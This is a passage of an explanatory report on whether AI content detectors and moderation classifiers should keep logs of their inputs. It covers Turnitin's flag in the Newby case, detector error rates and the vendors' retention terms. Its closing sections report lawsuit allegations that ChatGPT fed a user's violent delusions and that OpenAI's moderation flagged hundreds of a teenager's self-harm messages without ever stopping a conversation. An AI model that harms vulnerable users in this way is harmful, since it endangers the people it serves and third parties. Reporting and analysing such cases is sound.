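# Should AI content detectors log their inputs to support later accountability?

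## What a detector does and what its log can contain

An AI content detector takes in a text, image, video or recording and judges whether AI made it or, for some detectors, whether it breaks a rule, whoever made it. Teachers run essays through detectors, and platforms and AI companies run them on what their users write. After each check, the detector's operator can keep the content, keep only the result, or keep nothing. That choice limits what anyone can find out later if a person disputes a result or suspects that the detector makes too many mistakes. It also determines how many of other people's essays, photographs and private messages the operator stores.

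In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a world history course. His professor ran it through Turnitin, a commercial service that many colleges use, and got an AI score of 100%. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judgment in Newby's later lawsuit, describes what followed. The professor gave the essay a zero and filed an academic integrity report. Newby denied using AI to write the essay, and his parents put it through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both returned 0%. The university found against him on 3 December and rejected his appeal four days later. He sued the following July, and on 28 January 2026, nearly fifteen months after he handed in the essay, Marber annulled the finding. Newsday reported that the family had by then spent six figures on legal costs.

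Nobody established who wrote the essay. Marber ruled on the university's conduct: the professor had sent an email that undercut his own accusation, and the integrity officer had ignored the two 0% results and also decided the appeal. Marber was never asked to decide why three detectors disagreed so completely about what was apparently the same text.

### Four kinds of detector

The detectors in Newby's case are statistical classifiers, which look for patterns in wording. University of Kentucky's CELT, a teaching centre that advises against using them for grading, describes two common methods: comparing a text's style with the known output of language models, and training a program on human and AI texts until it can separate them. An ordinary plagiarism checker can point to the document that a passage came from. A classifier has nothing to point to. Several early ones relied on perplexity,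 a measure of how improbable a language model rates a sequence of words, and people who write plainly in a second language also score low on it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. (Researchers who built detectors specially for one standardised exam got near-perfect separation and no such bias, so the result belongs to those detectors and those essays.)

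Better engineering cannot remove the errors altogether. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that a human writer produces the text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that an AI does. If human and AI texts are equally common, Schnell shows, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - TV\right], \quad TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_H(x) - P_A(x)|.$$

$TV$ is 0 when the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 when no text could come from both. At 0.9, even the best possible detector misjudges one text in twenty.

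Watermark and provenance checkers look for a mark that the generator left on purpose. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound, and provenance metadata is a signed note attached to the file, usually in a shared format called C2PA. OpenAI puts both into its images because a watermark can survive a screenshot while metadata carries more detail. The public tool previewed in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* checks uploaded images for either. Google opened its own checker, SynthID Detector, to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao services (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Finding a mark is close to proof of AI generation, but finding none proves little, since most generators are outside the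 scheme. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) makes the same point about clean scans.

A moderation classifier checks whether content breaks the rules of a platform or an AI lab. It typically computes a separate score for each rule, such as those on harassment or instructions for weapons, and each score has its own cut-off. The check runs automatically on each post or chat message, often without the writer knowing. Stored inputs are more useful here than with the other kinds of detector, because a moderator can read the post and decide whether it broke the rule, whereas rereading Newby's essay would not show who wrote it.

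A retrieval detector works by lookup. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed it for companies that sell access to a language model. The company stores every output of its model, encoded as a vector $\mathbf{y}_i$. To check a new text, encoded as $\mathbf{y}'$, the service finds the most similar stored entry and compares the similarity with a threshold $T$:

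$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'||\mathbf{y}_i|}, \quad \text{verdict "AI-generated" if score} > T.$$

An unaltered output scores 1.0, and paraphrasing lowers the score. Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that the service wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. Their better version caught 96.2% of GPT-3.5 passages that a rewriting program had heavily paraphrased, while OpenAI's classifier at the time caught 38.1%. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% on one collection and from 90.0% to 80.4% on another. The service missed most texts of about twenty words. It also misses anything from another company's model, or from an open model that people run on their own machines. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) adds that five rounds of paraphrasing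 can cut accuracy by 75%, and that parties to a lawsuit might ask a model company for access to its store.

### Output logs and input logs

Retrieval detection depends on a generator's output log, the AI company's record of what its model wrote for users. This is easy to confuse with a detector's input log, which is kept by whoever runs the detector and contains the text people submitted for checking, much of it written by humans. Keeping an input log does not change the verdict of any kind of detector. This report's question concerns only input logs, and an AI company could reasonably store outputs but not inputs, or the reverse.

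Whether an input log is enough to reproduce a verdict depends on the output log. Suppose a company matches an essay to a stored answer, then deletes that answer at its user's request. Rerunning even a perfect copy of the essay will now return "no match". The company can reproduce the original verdict only if it also kept the matched entry.

### From input to action

Several steps come between a text and any consequence when an instructor uses Turnitin's detector. The software first decides what to score. *AI writing detection model*, Turnitin's page of dated release notes, mentions a 300-word minimum and the exclusion of bibliographies. According to Turnitin's guide, the model then gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 and labels every sentence above a threshold as AI. The document's score is the percentage of sentences with that label. If it falls between 1% and 19%, the report shows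 an asterisk instead of a number because Turnitin wants to avoid false alarms. The instructor reads this verdict and decides on an action, such as a conversation, a zero, or a report to the integrity office.

Newby's 100% therefore meant that every sentence the system scored had cleared the threshold, not that there was a 100% probability that AI wrote the essay. A sentence that barely cleared the threshold counted as much as one that cleared it easily. Other detectors use percentages differently. Schnell's examples include a rescaled model score, a percentile against a reference collection and a similarity measure. An operator that stores only the final percentage loses the sentence scores, which would show whether the case was close.

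### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A false positive is content that the detector wrongly flags, such as a human essay labelled AI. A false negative is content that it wrongly lets through. Raising the threshold can only reduce false positives and increase false negatives. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured this trade-off by running two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers and on AI rewrites of them. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, moving Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of originals it flagged from 15.8% to 14.9% and raised the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.8%. Evasion had a much larger effect than the threshold. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI rewrites that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites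 AI text to escape detection.

Those flags on originals are hard to interpret because nobody knows which authors had used AI. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent originals in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues tie higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but the lack of flags on the older abstracts, including those in theology, suggests that some of the recent flags were correct. Measuring an error rate requires texts of known origin, and a log of inputs and verdicts does not by itself include that information.

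Even known error rates do not tell a teacher how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts checked. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of AI texts that the detector flags and $f$ for the share of human texts that it flags. Then

$$\Pr(\text{AI} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays ($s = 0.95$) and 5% of human-written ones ($f = 0.05$). Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-written, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-written. If half the essays are AI-written, that chance rises to 95%. The court's opinion gives no base rate for Newby's class, and probably no one knew it.

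### Submitter, subject and operator

Three parties can have a stake in a check. The submitter gives the content to the detector, the subject is the person the verdict affects, and the operator runs the detector. In the Adelphi check, the professor was the submitter, Newby was the subject and Turnitin was the operator. When Newby's parents tried the other two detectors, they were the submitters and their son was still the subject. With a moderation classifier on a chatbot, the user who types the message is usually both submitter and subject, and the AI company is the operator.

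The person with the most to gain or lose from a log often has no say in it. The professor chose to upload the essay, and Turnitin made its arrangements with the university. CELT warns instructors that uploading a student's text shares it with an outside organisation, that the text may identify its author even with the name removed, and that the work remains the student's intellectual property. A student might well want the operator to keep a record that could clear him and still object to a company holding his essay.

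### Five levels of record

A detector log is the stored record of a detector's checks, and it need not include the inputs. The options range from logging nothing to logging everything, and each level in the table below adds to the one above it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the input. Anyone with a copy of the input can confirm that it matches the fingerprint, though small edits can prevent a match, and nobody can turn the code back into the input.

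| Level | What the operator stores | What remains of the essay check a year later |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Nothing | Only the report the professor saved, reading 100% |
| Verdict record | Score, verdict, time and detector version | Confirmation that a particular version gave 100% on a particular day, to a text nobody can identify from the log |
| Fingerprint record | The same, plus a fingerprint of each input | Confirmation that the essay shown to the court is the text the detector scored, if someone still has an exact copy |
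| Sampled inputs | The same, plus the full text of, say, one check in a hundred | A 1% chance of the essay itself; otherwise as for the fingerprint record |
| All inputs | The same, plus the full text of every check | The essay itself, ready for someone to read or rescore |

Every record should include the detector version because detectors change over time. Turnitin updated its detection on 27 August and 14 October 2025, both between Newby's lawsuit and the ruling. It does not rescore old reports, so an instructor who wants the new score has to resubmit the essay. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* warns that a draft and a final version may score differently when an update falls between them. Anyone who reran Newby's essay in January 2026 would have used a different version of the detector from the one that flagged it. Without a version number, they could not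 have told whether a different score came from a change in the detector or a mistake in it.

A log can be useful even if it doesn't include the submitted text. For nine days in December 2023, a bug let Turnitin score submissions below its minimum length, which made those scores less reliable. An operator that had logged the time and word count of each check could find every affected report.

How long a detector keeps a record is a separate choice from how much the record contains. Rijo reports that SynthID Detector deletes an upload after returning the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. This signature is roughly a fingerprint record, and it would be of no use in a dispute that began a month later.

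### Accountability

An operator is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) draws on research about governments and calls this judge a forum, which can ask for information, discuss it with the party concerned, and sanction that party. Kun argues that without sanctions there is no accountability. A log helps only with providing information. Kun also notes that a forum can often get detailed information only if the party it is judging cooperates. This applies to a detector log because the operator writes it, holds it and can delete it.

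In Newby's case the forum was a court, and Adelphi had to answer to it. Marber rejected the university's explanation and ordered it to expunge his record. Its handling of the complaint gave her sufficient grounds, so she didn't need the detector's log. If Adelphi had followed its own rules and still found against him, the case would have depended on how much weight Turnitin's score deserved as evidence, and Turnitin was not a party to the case.

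## What detector vendors, platforms and AI labs keep today

Adelphi's settings probably determined whether Turnitin still had Newby's essay when he sued. Each university decides much of what Turnitin keeps after a check. AI labs give their business customers a similar choice, and some of those customers can ask the lab to keep nothing.

### Turnitin's archive of student papers

Besides its AI detector, Turnitin has an older similarity check that compares an essay with web pages, journals, books and an archive of papers that other students have handed in. The archive is how Turnitin catches a student who copied from a friend at another university.

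Turnitin's *Submission storage options* describes three settings for an assignment. Turnitin can add the papers to a standard repository and compare them with submissions from other institutions. It can add them to a repository for that university alone, in which case it will miss matches with papers from anywhere else. Or it can add them to neither and still produce a similarity report. According to the *Privacy Policy* of Gradescope, a grading tool that Turnitin owns, a school's administrator decides whether papers enter the archive and whether students may opt out.

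Turnitin's archive exists for matching, and its AI detector does not need it to produce a score. But the archive does preserve the text itself, which is the hardest thing to recover later. Reviewing a disputed AI score also requires the sentence scores and the detector version. Turnitin's privacy policy mentions neither in its long list of collected data, though the company may well keep them.

Turnitin's policy (2026), in the version dated 4 February, gives no fixed period for keeping personal information. It commits Turnitin to keep the information for as long as its purposes require, which varies by type of information, and then delete it. Turnitin may keep anonymised data for longer. Under the user licence, students outside the European Union grant Turnitin a "perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable license" to use their papers to provide and improve its services, according to Times Higher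 Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). The licence does not require Turnitin to keep the papers, so a student who needed a deleted essay as evidence would have no complaint under it.

At least one contract sets a clearer timetable for keeping reports. In its terms for schools in Connecticut, Turnitin (2025) promised to make reasonable efforts to keep each paper's originality report online for 180 days after the class's archive date. After that, a school has to ask for the report and gets it only if it is still available. If the same terms had applied at Adelphi and Newby's class had an archive date of 31 December 2024, the 180 days would have ended on 29 June 2025, before he sued in July. The promise may not cover AI scores, because an originality report sets out matching passages.

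A student who wants a paper deleted also has to ask the university. An instructor can file a request for an administrator to approve or reject, or an administrator can delete the paper directly after searching for it by its number or the student's email address. Turnitin tells customers that its support team does not handle these requests. According to Imperial College London's *Delete a paper*, an approved request removes the uploaded file, any grading and the similarity report, and administrators have 30 days to reverse the deletion. Judging from the two notices, it seems the University of Bristol has since told its staff that Turnitin was ending this grace period on 23 January, after which neither an administrator nor Turnitin can recover a deleted paper.

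This arrangement makes sense for privacy, because the university is responsible for its students' records. It is awkward in a misconduct case, because the institution accusing the student can also permanently erase both the essay and the report in a single step.

### Whether student papers train the detector

The University of Ottawa's *Data Usage Rights* (2025) reproduces a clause from a Turnitin contract that allows the company to use submissions to improve its products and develop new ones, including AI products, as long as this identifies neither the university nor its students. Turnitin may train its AI detector services on a customer's submissions only if the customer has switched the detector on and does not use a private repository, so the university mostly controls whether this happens. Turnitin also agrees not to pass submissions to outside AI companies for training their models.

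A university that wants to use Turnitin's detector without having its students' essays train it apparently has to keep the essays in a private repository. Turnitin then no longer matches them against papers from other universities.

One line of the clause makes it unclear whether Turnitin can train its detector on submitted essays. It describes the permitted uses as producing "purely statistical data", such as word counts and the language of a submission. Word counts would be of little use for training a detector, and if Turnitin used nothing else, the separate conditions on detector training would be pointless. The more natural reading is that it can train on the essays, but neither a student nor a university's lawyer could be sure of that from the text.

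Turnitin planned to introduce a new user licence on 14 July 2026 with terms on the use of student work for "improving or developing AI tools". British higher education bodies intervened the day before, and the company paused the change for 60 days. By 23 July it had ruled out any update during the 2026–27 academic year, according to *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026), a notice to staff and students at the University of Sussex. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Turnitin still intends to return to the plan, but no earlier than 1 September 2027.

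Some universities are leaving Turnitin anyway. The University of Southampton will not renew its contract, and pointed out that any institution that stayed would have had to accept the new terms. University College London is phasing out Feedback Studio, the Turnitin product its students use to submit work, during the current academic year, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Loughborough welcomed Turnitin's assurances, and Imperial has changed nothing for this year.

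Turnitin's assurances about student work are limited. The company says it does not use student work to train generative AI, the kind that writes text, and has no plans to. Dickinson (2026), an officer of York Students' Union, objects in *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays* that the proposed terms covered AI tools in general, and that having no plans is not a contractual guarantee. Dickinson adds that anonymising an essay addresses data protection but not copyright, because putting the essay in a training set still involves copying it. Dickinson also argues that students cannot meaningfully consent when their department requires them to submit through Turnitin.

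There is less dispute about detectors, because Turnitin told Times Higher Education that it may use anonymised submissions to improve its detection and assessment tools. The Ottawa clause was already online the previous October, so any customer with similar terms had agreed to detector training months before the new licence caused alarm. Thomas Lancaster, a teaching fellow at Imperial with no inside knowledge of the company, thought Turnitin was handling permissions properly, and suggested that universities and students undervalue what they hand over.

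The dispute matters for accountability mainly because it pushes universities to store less. A university that responds by switching off the archive or changing vendors may protect its students' work but lose the copy that could have cleared a student accused of using AI.

### Copyleaks and the open checkers

Copyleaks, another commercial detector, publishes a detailed account of its testing that bears only indirectly on retention. Copyleaks (2026) tested version 11 of its detector on 10 September on texts that, it reports, nobody had previously submitted to it for AI detection. The company may have checked the texts against a record of past submissions, for which fingerprints would be enough. Or it may have inferred, less certainly, that they were new to it because it gathered them from places its customers were unlikely to have used. The account does not specify how long Copyleaks stores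 what customers submit, but this is not evidence that it deletes submissions.

Copyleaks logs every error it finds in testing, sorted by type, so its engineers can look for patterns. The log covers texts whose origin the company believes it already knows, so it would not show a student whether the detector had made the same kind of mistake on their essay.

Google's SynthID Detector keeps only a signature of the file, for 24 hours, so someone who checks a photograph and is challenged two days later will have to rely on a screenshot of the result and a copy of the photograph. This is less of a problem than with an essay classifier, because anyone with the photograph can rerun the check and the watermark will normally still be there.

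OpenAI also offers developers a moderation endpoint, an address to which their software can send text or images and get back scores for harmful content. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation listed no retention of what developers send there and no use of it for training. OpenAI does keep usage statistics and account data, which do not contain the content. A small forum that hides a comment because of these scores therefore cannot get the comment from OpenAI later. If the forum did not save the comment and the scores itself, nobody can review the decision.

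### A platform's enforcement record

Social platforms judge far more content than universities do, and they record their decisions more carefully. The record for a removed post ordinarily includes an identifier for the post, the rule it broke, whether software or a person found it and made the decision, what action the platform took, and the result of any appeal. A moderator can use these entries to trace a single removal, and an auditor can use them to count how many automated removals the platform reversed.

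Part of this record is public in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a database that the European Commission runs. Each entry gives the restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the type of content and the degree of automation, but leaves out the post and its author. Platforms publish appeal results only as totals, in their own transparency reports. A researcher can use the database to find that a platform automatically removed many videos under one rule last month, but not to view the videos and check whether the rule applied.

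The platform itself needs to keep more than the public entry. A reviewer who hears an appeal has to see the post, so the platform cannot destroy it as soon as it is hidden from the public. The public entry does not cover how long the platform keeps the hidden copy or which employees can open it.

### What OpenAI keeps from its API

AI labs run moderation classifiers on people's conversations with their models, so a lab's log of prompts and responses is also a log of the classifiers' inputs. The labs' terms differ between consumer apps and the API, which other companies use to build the models into their own software.

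OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its service or other people. By default, then, it stores every input for most uses of its models, though audio transcription is an exception. If a developer stores a conversation through OpenAI's conversation feature, it stays until the developer deletes it, so the text can remain after the classifier's record is gone.

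Developers can have their content left out of the logs if OpenAI approves them for Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention. The two options differ mainly in whether OpenAI's product features may still store anything. Under both, the customer is responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. OpenAI promises to exclude "customer content", and its description of the logs treats the classifier outputs derived from that content as separate. Read literally, this could allow OpenAI to keep the scores without the text, which would leave a verdict record, though OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

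Even these customers do not always get zero retention. OpenAI scans image and file uploads for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags, whatever the customer's settings, so that a person can review it. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models and replace it with one of two alternatives.

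Under its Safety Retention policy, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. Under Private Retention, it stores content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. For at least some endpoints, these logs hold flagged requests and a sample of all requests, which automated systems review. Private Retention is the closest current practice to the level of sampled inputs. Its logs are awkward for settling disputes because nobody at the company can ordinarily read the disputed message, though a court order presumably could change that.

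### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes longer retention periods, with separate ones for text and scores. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, it keeps the prompts and responses for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. When someone sends feedback on a response, for instance with the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

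According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, ordinary chats on personal Claude accounts are kept until the user deletes them, and Anthropic then clears them from its storage within 30 days. A user who allows training on their chats also allows Anthropic to keep them, with identifying details removed, for up to five years. Flagged chats have the same two-year and seven-year limits as they do for companies.

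The gap between those two limits matters to anyone a classifier has wrongly flagged. If a chemistry teacher asks Claude about a toxic gas in December 2026 and the classifier treats the question as an attempt to make a weapon, Anthropic can keep the conversation until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For the last five of those years, it could still count the score against the teacher, but nobody could read the conversation to check the score. The seven-year store is a verdict record, and unless Anthropic also keeps a fingerprint of the conversation, the teacher could not prove which conversation the score referred to.

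These are also maximum periods. A company that keeps a record for "up to" two years can delete it after a week, so a user cannot count on having it as evidence. The periods apply to flagged chats, and Anthropic gives no comparable period for the scores of chats it let through, which someone would need to look for harmful messages that the classifier missed.

Anthropic's descriptions do not quite agree on how long it keeps ordinary API data. The commercial terms, in a copy from June 2026, refer to automatic deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood on 25 November, describes prompts and outputs as not retained by default. Both can be true if 30 days is a maximum. But Anthropic also offers a zero-retention arrangement, which customers must request from its sales team, and they would have little reason to request it if the company stored nothing by default. It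 seems safer to assume that Anthropic may store an ordinary API prompt for up to 30 days.

Under the zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Flagged content is again the exception, and Anthropic can keep it for up to two years regardless of what the customer has agreed. A hospital or law firm with this arrangement therefore has no log of its ordinary conversations at Anthropic, but may have a log of the few that a classifier flagged, some of which will be false positives. The people who were wrongly flagged have the best chance of proving the error, but Anthropic also keeps their private text, which it does not do for people who were never flagged.

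Anthropic has replaced the maximum retention period with a minimum for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models released since June 2026, for which the company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days. This requirement overrides zero retention by default, and business customers have disputed it.

### Who can read the stored text

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the data the company keeps under this rule, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which is unusually specific about staff access. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after a classifier has flagged it. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or alter. Some organisations can also get their own record of access and hold the encryption keys themselves.

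Such a log shows who has looked at the stored messages, which a detector's ordinary log cannot do. But the log belongs to Anthropic, and individual users have no stated right to see it. Turnitin describes its protections for student papers more generally, listing encryption, firewalls and a yearly audit by an outside firm. It does not mention a record of which employees open which essays.

### Current practice on the five levels

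The retention periods below come from the operators' published terms. The Turnitin rows combine its general terms with the Connecticut contract, and other customers may have negotiated different terms.

| Service | What the operator keeps | For how long | Level of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, paper in the archive | The essay and its report | No fixed period; administrators can delete | All inputs |
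| Turnitin, paper not in the archive | The report, and possibly the uploaded file | Report online for 180 days after the class's archive date | Verdict record at least |
| Copyleaks | Not stated in its test report | Not stated there | Unknown |
| Google's SynthID Detector | A signature of the file | 24 hours | Fingerprint record for a day |
| Platform moderation, public EU entry | Decision, ground and degree of automation | Depends on the database, not on the post | Verdict record |
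| OpenAI, moderation endpoint | No submitted content | Not applicable | No record, unless the developer makes one |
| OpenAI, API by default | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | All inputs |
| OpenAI, API with zero retention | Suspected child abuse images; possibly classifier outputs | Not stated | No record or verdict record |
| OpenAI, API with private retention | Encrypted content, on some endpoints only flagged requests and a sample | Not stated separately | Sampled inputs, or all inputs |
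| Anthropic, API by default | Prompts and responses | At most 30 days | All inputs |
| Anthropic, consumer apps | Chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | All inputs |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Text and classifier scores | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | All inputs, then verdict record |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days by default | All inputs |

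## Using the log to check a disputed verdict

Someone who wants to recheck a detector's verdict needs the same input, the same detector version and the same threshold. Write $f_v(x)$ for the score that version $v$ gives an input $x$, and $T$ for the threshold. The detector flags the input when

$$f_v(x) > T,$$

so a change in any of the three can change the verdict. The retention terms that operators publish deal with inputs and sometimes scores, and rarely mention versions or thresholds.

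Suppose a classifier gave a chat message a score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5 and blocked it, and the user objects. If nobody kept the message, she can retype it from memory, but a small change in wording may change the score. If the operator has replaced the detector, the new one may return 0.41, which could mean that the old detector was wrong, that the new one is, or that the operator misreported the original score. If nobody recorded the threshold, she can't tell whether the score should have led to a block, even if a rerun returns 0.62 again.

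The log has to include all the input the detector used. If a classifier reads the previous twenty messages before it scores the latest one, a copy of the latest message is not enough.

A successful rerun shows that the detector gave this verdict on this content, but not that the verdict was correct. A reader can often judge whether it was correct from the text of a chat message, even if the operator retired the classifier long ago, but not from the text of an essay.

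### The accused student

Orion Newby and his professor both still had Newby's essay, but neither seems to have had the other information needed to recheck it. The record before Marber included the professor's report with the Turnitin score, Newby's written objections citing his parents' two checks, the emails between the parties and Adelphi's two codes of conduct. She doesn't mention the detector version, sentence scores or any attempt to run the essay through the detector again.

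The evidence was thin partly because the case ended early. Adelphi asked Marber to dismiss it based on documentary evidence, but she held that the university's memos, emails and affirmations did not qualify. She then ruled for Newby without requiring Adelphi to file a full answer. Her review was also narrow, because a New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. She found faults in how Adelphi handled the complaint and the appeal, and also found that it had denied Newby an adviser of his choice, which its code promised him.

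CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI, but Marber made no such finding. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have been reluctant to overturn schools' academic integrity decisions, which is a reason to doubt that many other students will win this way.

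If Turnitin could still have run its November 2024 version on the essay, a second score of 100% would have shown that the professor reported the result accurately. A much lower score would have pointed to a fault in the original check, or to a different file. Neither score would have settled the accusation that Newby used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can also generate text. The professor wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI fabricated the essay, so the dispute may have been about whether the program corrected his sentences or wrote them. Drafts, the document's edit history, and an account from the tutor who helped him through a university support programme would have been better evidence on that point than any detector.

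Universities hear most misconduct appeals in private, so there is little public evidence of how often people try and fail to reproduce a detector's report. Nobody appears to have tried in Newby's case, so it is unclear whether anyone could have reproduced the report.

The operator does not need to store the essay for this kind of dispute. The student normally has a copy, and a university that brings a misconduct case ought to keep one. Adelphi's notice to Newby promised that the university would keep the professor's report and its supporting evidence. Turnitin would have to supply what only it has: the detector version, the threshold, the sentence scores, and a fingerprint of the essay to confirm that both sides have the same text. It would also have to spend money and some engineering effort keeping old versions of the detector in working order, since a version number is of little use if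 nobody can run that version.

This arrangement fails if the student has lost the file and the university has deleted it. That seems a good reason to stop universities from deleting evidence in open cases, and a weaker reason for Turnitin to keep everyone's essays.

### The removed post

People often type a post straight into an app and have no other copy. After the platform removes it, they may remember roughly what they wrote, but an appeal can depend on the exact wording, for example whether a joke contained a threat.

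The input is the most important thing to keep here, because a reviewer can usually decide the appeal by reading the post. The version and threshold matter only if the platform wants to know why the classifier made the mistake, and the person who wants her post back cares less about that.

A platform could send the user a copy of her removed post with the removal notice and keep only a fingerprint, which would let a reviewer spot an altered copy. It could instead issue a signed receipt confirming that the copy is authentic. Either method would work for many ordinary text posts, but a platform cannot send back an image of child abuse. It also cannot always give the user the context. A reply that looks abusive on its own may be quoting the post above it, which belongs to someone else who may since have deleted it.

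In those cases the platform has to keep the content itself, at least for as long as the user can appeal, a period that the law sets in some places. This is not a reason to keep the content for years, because the user gains little from the platform's copy once the time for an appeal has passed.

An account ban is harder to recheck than the removal of a single post. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI's automated systems scan content and refer high-risk behaviour to human reviewers, a process that can lead to restrictions or a ban. The decision may depend on a pattern across many conversations, and the ban itself may lock the user out of them. Such a user can do very little to contest the ban unless the company keeps the conversations and lets a reviewer not involved in the ban read them.

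### People harmed by content that got through

A person harmed by someone else's conversation usually never had the input that the detector checked, and may not know that the detector let it through.

A woman suing as Doe is in this position. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that ChatGPT fed another user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She also alleges that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company called it extremely serious but then neither followed up nor restricted his account. The man was later arrested on four felony charges. Doe could save a copy of her notice but had no way to save his chats.

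The only other person with a copy is the user, who may have good reason to delete it, so if the operator keeps nothing, there may be nothing to recheck. The third party's claim is therefore the strongest argument for having the operator store inputs. Acting on it would also require the most storage, because nobody knows in advance which of the messages a classifier lets through will matter. A log of only flagged messages is much smaller, but it leaves out the false negatives this person needs to find.

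### What the Raines allege about moderation scores

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations by searching his devices. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the complaint they filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, they write that OpenAI's role would otherwise "have remained hidden forever". What follows is their account, not a court's finding.

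The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and image their son sent, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. They allege that OpenAI's systems nonetheless never stopped a conversation.

These figures are hard to interpret because the Raines do not give the threshold. If 377 messages were flagged and only 181 scored above 50%, the threshold was apparently below 50% for at least some of the other 196. A threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags from the same conversations. Twenty-three flags in seven months might still be far too many to ignore, but they would have given a company a different warning than 377 would.

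It is also unclear when the scores were computed. The Raines say OpenAI's systems recorded them in real time, but that part of the complaint does not explain how the family obtained them. Plaintiffs do not usually have the other side's internal records when they file a complaint. OpenAI offers its moderation endpoint to outside developers, so the Raines' lawyers may have run the chats from Adam's devices through it. If OpenAI stored the scores at the time, they are evidence of what its systems had detected. If the lawyers computed them later, they show what OpenAI could have detected, and only to the extent that the public tool matched whatever ChatGPT used in those months. A log with the date and software version for each score would settle this.

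The last photograph Adam sent was of a noose. According to the complaint, OpenAI's Moderation API scored it at 0% for self-harm, although by then he had discussed hanging 42 times. The Raines argue that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and that doing so would have revealed a user in crisis. If they are right, a reviewer might find the failure by rechecking the photograph along with the earlier messages, but rechecking it alone would give 0% again and reveal little.

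OpenAI relies on the same conversations, arguing in a November 2025 court filing that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statement that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. A log of only the 377 flags could not have supported or refuted any of this. An operator may therefore have its own reasons to keep the text, though it would presumably be less keen to keep text that hurts its defence.

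The Raines later amended their complaint, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting. They now allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm in the months before their son died, and accuse it of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference. The chats alone cannot prove that. A court would also need a dated record of which rules and thresholds applied in each month, and only OpenAI could have kept one.

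### What OpenAI's flag showed in Tumbler Ridge

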